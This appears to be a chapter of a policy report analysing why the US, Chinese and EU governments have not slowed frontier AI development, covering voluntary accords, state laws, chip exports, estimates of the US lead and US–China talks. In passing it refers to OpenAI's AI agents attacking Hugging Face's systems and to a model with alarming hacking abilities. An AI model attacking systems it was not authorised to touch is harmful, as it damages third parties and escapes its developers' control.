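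Even clear answers would cover only two companies, and they are hardly independent cases. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the two compete for the same staff and customers, and the same attack on Hugging Face influenced both. Their leaders also worried about catastrophe long before the companies had significant products to sell. A developer whose managers don't believe the danger is real could face the same commercial pressure and never pause.

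## Governments that want both growth and safety: the United States, China and the European Union

A government could limit how fast companies develop AI, which rival companies cannot arrange among themselves. By December 2026 the United States, China and the European Union had all adopted some AI safety measures, but none had limited the speed of development. Officials in all three expect AI to bring growth, and American and Chinese officials also fear each other.

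### What the White House expects from AI

The Great Divergence is historians' name for the period when industrialising countries became much richer than the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI could cause a second one. The Council, which advises the president, describes the administration's goal as American dominance in AI, to be achieved through faster innovation, more data centres, deregulation and technology exports.

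The paper shows the United States ahead on most measures. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9 billion in China. That comparison overstates the American lead because it excludes public spending, which in China was an estimated $56 billion for 2025, according to a figure the paper cites. The American lead in models is much smaller. Seven countries have a model among the world's best 200, and the last of these countries is only 11 months behind the first.

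The Council collects estimates of how much AI will raise GDP, mostly over about ten years. They range from about 1 percent to 45 percent, with Goldman Sachs in the middle at 7 percent. The Council also expects deregulation to add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades, but that figure covers the whole economy, so it does not measure the cost of AI safety rules. The Council mentions a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson in which AI able to do all human work brings growth of 45 percent a year, but treats such AI as outside the scope of its analysis.

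This leaves a gap in the argument, because a second Great Divergence would need something like Hanson's AI, while the forecasts the Council relies on describe a useful but ordinary technology. If the 7 percent gain builds up evenly over ten years and a one-year delay postpones all of it, the United States would lose 7 percent of one year's GDP, or about $2 trillion. At the $10 million per life that US policymakers use, a 0.06 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that killed all 340 million Americans would be worth the same amount. A reduction of about half a percentage point would offset even Sytsma's much higher cost of delay, 60 percent of a year's GDP.

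An administration that cared only about its citizens' incomes and lives should therefore accept a year's delay for a small gain in safety. It could still refuse if it believed that waiting would not make AI safer, or if it feared what a rival would do in the meantime.

### Trump's refusal and the White House Accord

Trump gives the second reason, which is to preserve American leadership in AI. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reports that he answered the September calls for a slowdown with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" When he met Xi Jinping at the White House later that month, he said this was why he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

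On 29 September he unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives who signed it, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Each company that signed agreed to four layers of control:

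- It monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in hacking and in biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports of both and oversees the repairs.

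The accord has no penalties or legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later write into law. Even without such laws, a public promise can have some legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue a company that deceives its customers about what it does.

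The four layers do not address the pace of development, so the accord barely reduces risk in Gan's model. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The administration has been stricter about releases. After Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a model with alarming hacking abilities, the White House set up what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models". The administration rejects a general slowdown, but it will hold back a particular model when it sees a direct threat to national security. The company can still train its next model in the meantime.

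### The states go further than Washington

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order meant to reduce state barriers to AI. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the two most important state laws on advanced AI remain law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

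Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that requirements of this kind are cheap. Testing whether a model can attack infrastructure or help make a biological weapon takes some staff and computing power, but it costs a tiny fraction of what training does. The Council of Economic Advisers puts the cost of training xAI's Grok 4 at $490 million, so a $5 million evaluation would have added about 1 percent.

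The fines are small too. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The laws probably work mainly through publicity and the internal documents they require companies to write. Like the accord, they let companies decide how fast to develop AI.

### Why the European Union postponed its rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on *high-risk* uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies that supply such systems must manage the risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

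The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the law took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the first duties would have applied. It also banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate imagery.

The European Commission's reasons were that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, and that it wanted to make European business more competitive by cutting the cost of regulation. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned in his 2024 report on competitiveness that Europe was falling behind in technology and that its digital rules burdened young companies.

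The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the EU's share of world output fell from 27 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 2025, and that private AI investment between 2013 and 2024 was about $50 billion in the EU and more than $470 billion in the United States. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not begun to apply in those years, so they can explain very little of the gap. The Commission estimated that its full package of digital simplifications, including the AI changes, would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029, or about 0.03 percent of one year's EU output.

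The postponement also has little effect on the race to build more powerful models, because delaying rules on hiring software does not help anyone train a better model and few leading developers are European. The Commission's proposal left in place separate duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models, who have had to assess and reduce large-scale risks since August 2025. Those duties apply to American companies that sell in Europe, and the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide revenue, about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. European law is much tougher than the White House Accord on this point, provided the Commission is willing to enforce it against American companies during a trade dispute.

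### Whether China aims at the frontier or at wide use

China's main policy document on AI, the "AI Plus" initiative, focuses on adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025 with the goal of spreading AI devices and agents to more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation, and sets no date for reaching AGI. A 2017 plan did aim to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030.

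Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) finds that describing a single race oversimplifies what the two countries want. Private investors drive American AI and have put the country ahead in large models and software. Chinese planners want cheaper computing and a chip industry that needs no foreign suppliers. China leads in AI for physical machines.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than the plans. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT appeared, and that ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to pursue AGI. These companies have much less money than their American rivals. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

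The Chinese government mostly aims for wide use of AI, while several companies aim to build frontier models. These goals overlap, because better models are also useful in factories and a domestic chip industry would serve both. The government could also change course quickly if it decided the frontier mattered more.

China's binding safety rules deal mostly with the content AI produces for the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk to check, mainly political and violent content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. An official AI safety framework also discusses the danger that people could lose control of AI, but it is not binding.

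These rules can delay a product, but a company can keep training while it waits for approval. A model as capable as Mythos would be a harder test for Beijing. In June 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.AI, predicted that China would have one before the end of the year. Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights, and after that nobody can recall the model. To restrict such a model, Beijing would have to act before its release, as Washington did with Mythos.

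### Would a slower America lose its lead?

The binding rules that Amodei and Altman have proposed would apply to all American developers but not to Chinese ones. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

In late 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, published an analysis of what would happen if the United States slowed its AI development. It begins with how much Chinese developers depend on American ones. Epoch AI's comparisons put Chinese models about seven months behind American models on average. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated the gap from computing power. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese competitors, which by past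 experience should give them a 13-month lead. IFP calculates that Chinese developers recover half of that lead through distillation (training on American models' answers).

ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. It compares following to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind. Besides distilling, a follower can buy training data more cheaply a few months later, read about methods that already work, or steal secrets.

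ChinaTalk first considers a slowdown that limits inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI in AI research. If each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months, IFP's figures imply 3.25 months per doubling. The table applies this rate to a cut in American computing power, assuming that China's stays the same and that copying always recovers half of the lead.

| Share of computing power the US gives up | Lead without copying | Lead with copying |
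|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 10% | 12.5 months | 6.3 months |
| 50% | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 90% | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

American developers could give up three quarters of their computing power and still be ahead. Assuming no copying, spending 1 percent of their computing power on safety tests would shorten the lead by about a day and a half. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that input limits would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

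The table describes a single cut, but a ceiling that stopped American computing power from growing would do far more damage over time. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year. If China's computing power grew at that pace while America's did not grow, the 16-fold American advantage would disappear in two years.

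Limits on automated research are harder to judge, because nobody knows how much AI progress will speed up further AI research. If the effect is weak, a country gives up little by accepting a limit. If AI is about to make research several times as fast, a country that gave up this speedup could lose its lead within months to one that did not, though China would need many chips to run enough AI researchers to take the lead.

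### What happens when companies hold models back

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, a rule requires companies to hold new models longer for testing before releasing them. This also delays Chinese developers, because they cannot copy the models until they can use them.

OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their best models internal for some time before releasing them. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds two months to the real American lead, so China is seven months behind the best released models but nine months behind the best internal ones. Suppose a law made American companies wait another six months before each release. If China could only copy released models, it would fall 15 months behind. But it could stay about 13.5 months behind through its own efforts, so the real gap would grow from 9 months to 13.5. The gap between the models that customers can buy would shrink from 7 months to 5.5.

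Delayed releases therefore seem to threaten the American lead much less than input limits do, but they also do less for safety. Companies would keep developing models at the same speed and would wait eight months before releasing each one. Longer internal use would also make a secret lead more profitable, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless evaluators inside the companies reported on progress.

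Newer safeguards could make China's dependence clearer. Anthropic says early evidence shows that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data, mainly because its models hide their reasoning. ChinaTalk doubts this will last. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and researchers have shown that a model can learn to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Customers can also still see every action Claude takes when it writes software, so hiding its reasoning gives the least protection in programming. Programming is where Chinese developers have copied most and come closest to American models, and it is also the skill that matters most for automated research and hacking.

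### How long the lead would last

ChinaTalk's estimates do not specify whether the progress China has already copied is a permanent gain. If it is, China would continue from its present level at today's American pace. If China has only received early what it would have discovered later, it would make little progress until its own research caught up with what it had copied. The two assumptions give very different dates for China overtaking a slower United States.

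| American pace | Copied progress is permanent | China first has to catch up with what it copied |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | 13.5 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 27 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 54 months |

Neither column supports the claim that every month counts in deciding who leads. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, even if every American company joined it. But if the United States alone stopped completely, China would overtake it after 7 months in the first column and 13.5 in the second. At best, such a pause would provide the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. If the United States instead worked at three-quarters speed for two years, it would gain six months of extra time and still be ahead in both columns.

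*America First*, another newsletter article, adds that pacing American developers would probably also slow the freely available models that other countries build with their help. This would give the American public more time before anyone could download a dangerous model, a safety gain that is missed by looking only at the size of the lead.

### The case that China will catch up anyway

Some people close to the Chinese AI industry expect it to catch up even if the United States does not slow down. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Yao Shunyu, chief scientist for AI at Tencent, considered this realistic within three to five years, though he named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would surpass OpenAI or Anthropic in that time at less than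 20 percent, but even a 15 percent chance would worry an American president who thought the loss would be permanent.

The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 made many Americans more nervous. Aqib Zakaria writes in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that the United States had been pulling further ahead in the months before the release, and that everyone in American AI was a little afraid after it.

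Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that models are turning into commodities. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese, largely because they are cheap. This is a good reason to expect China to win customers, but it weakens the case for racing, because a country loses little by giving up a lead if nobody can keep one for long.

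A more serious worry is that China could fall behind in models and still gain more from AI. It has the factories and, according to Brookings, leads in physical AI. In Sytsma's model, a country also learns by using AI widely, so a follower that put decent models into every factory could outgrow a leader whose firms were slow to adopt better ones. In that case, the pace of American research would not decide which country gained more.

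News at the end of 2026 mostly suggested that China would not take the lead in AI soon. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that open models, many of which are Chinese, could fall nine months behind, up from three to six. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese outlet's paraphrase of ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming, who told staff that distilling Claude could narrow the gap but would hardly let them surpass it. Copying might not be enough to overtake a leader that is still advancing at full speed, but it would be enough if the leader had stopped.

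No estimate of its lead in AI may reassure the United States enough to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. If companies extended the lead by automating their own research, they would also make development more dangerous, so trying to gain time for a slowdown might increase the risks it was meant to prevent.

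### Selling chips to a rival

In its chip policy, the US government weighs income against its lead in AI. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, though not its best, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach $50 billion a year. The government's share of that would be $12.5 billion, or 0.04 percent of American GDP.

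This is a lot of money for Nvidia but very little for the country. If imported chips doubled China's computing power, IFP's figures imply that the American lead, assuming no copying, would shrink by 3.25 months. A government that believed every month counted should not accept that loss for this amount of money.

A better argument for the sales than income is that Chinese developers who can buy American chips have less reason to help Huawei and other Chinese firms build a replacement. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that developers train almost all Chinese models on American hardware, and treats technology exports as part of American dominance. This argument is weaker now because China has bought so few of the chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing a "paucity of orders"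 for the H200 as China builds up its own chip industry.

The United States took a further step to protect its lead on 19 November 2026, when a rule took effect that requires licences before Chinese companies can rent large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the rule could delay Z.AI's next flagship model into 2027, and that Moonshot could take a year or more between major releases instead of its usual six months. If these accounts are right, the rule would slow at least one Chinese developer about as much as the half-speed scenario above would slow American ones.

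The same rule also works against growth. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia now have more capacity than they can rent out, which may reduce their future orders of American chips. The administration accepted that loss. However, it acted amid allegations of Chinese spying around Nvidia, which China denies, so politics may explain the timing better than any estimate of the lead.

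### What the US–China dialogue has produced

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the dialogue would meet by November. Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

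Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI launch a major military operation by itself. A vaguer account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

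The military promise extends one that Joe Biden and Xi made in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises are hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell by examining a missile or drone whether a person will approve its launch. The incident channel may be more useful. If one country's AI agent accidentally attacked the other's systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick explanation could keep the victim from treating the attack as deliberate.

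None of the reported outcomes limits the pace of AI development. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. The two countries would find it hard to agree on a limit, because a cap on capability would favour China and a cap on the rate of progress would favour the United States. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

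### Does growth explain these choices?

Governments that mainly wanted growth would trade chips freely, share technology with anyone who paid for it, and delay AI only when the expected harm exceeded the lost income. The chip dispute is the clearest case where growth conflicts with national position, and the United States and China have mostly chosen position. The United States gave up sales to slow Chinese developers, and China gave up better chips to avoid depending on American suppliers. Both gave up some growth now, though each would say it was protecting its later growth.

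The prospect of growth still matters to the rivalry. Officials apparently expect AI to produce something closer to the economies that Davidson and Sytsma describe, where a lead turns into lasting power, even though the official paper leaves such AI out. If they expected only the 7 percent in the Council's middle forecast, a lead would not seem worth defending. Growth therefore gives the United States a reason to fear losing, and the published growth figures serve mainly to justify a policy based on that fear.

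A growth explanation fits Europe better, since Europe has no lead to protect and the Commission openly named competitiveness as a goal. But the likely savings are so small that the missing standards and pressure from business probably mattered more. Of the three, China's AI Plus programme is aimed most purely at growth and least at being first.

The difference affects what could change these governments' minds. A finance ministry worried about lost output might accept a safety rule after seeing that it cost 1 percent of a training budget. An official who fears China would want to know whether Chinese developers would slow down too. That official would give more weight to ChinaTalk's estimates or a working inspection agreement with Beijing than to any GDP forecast.
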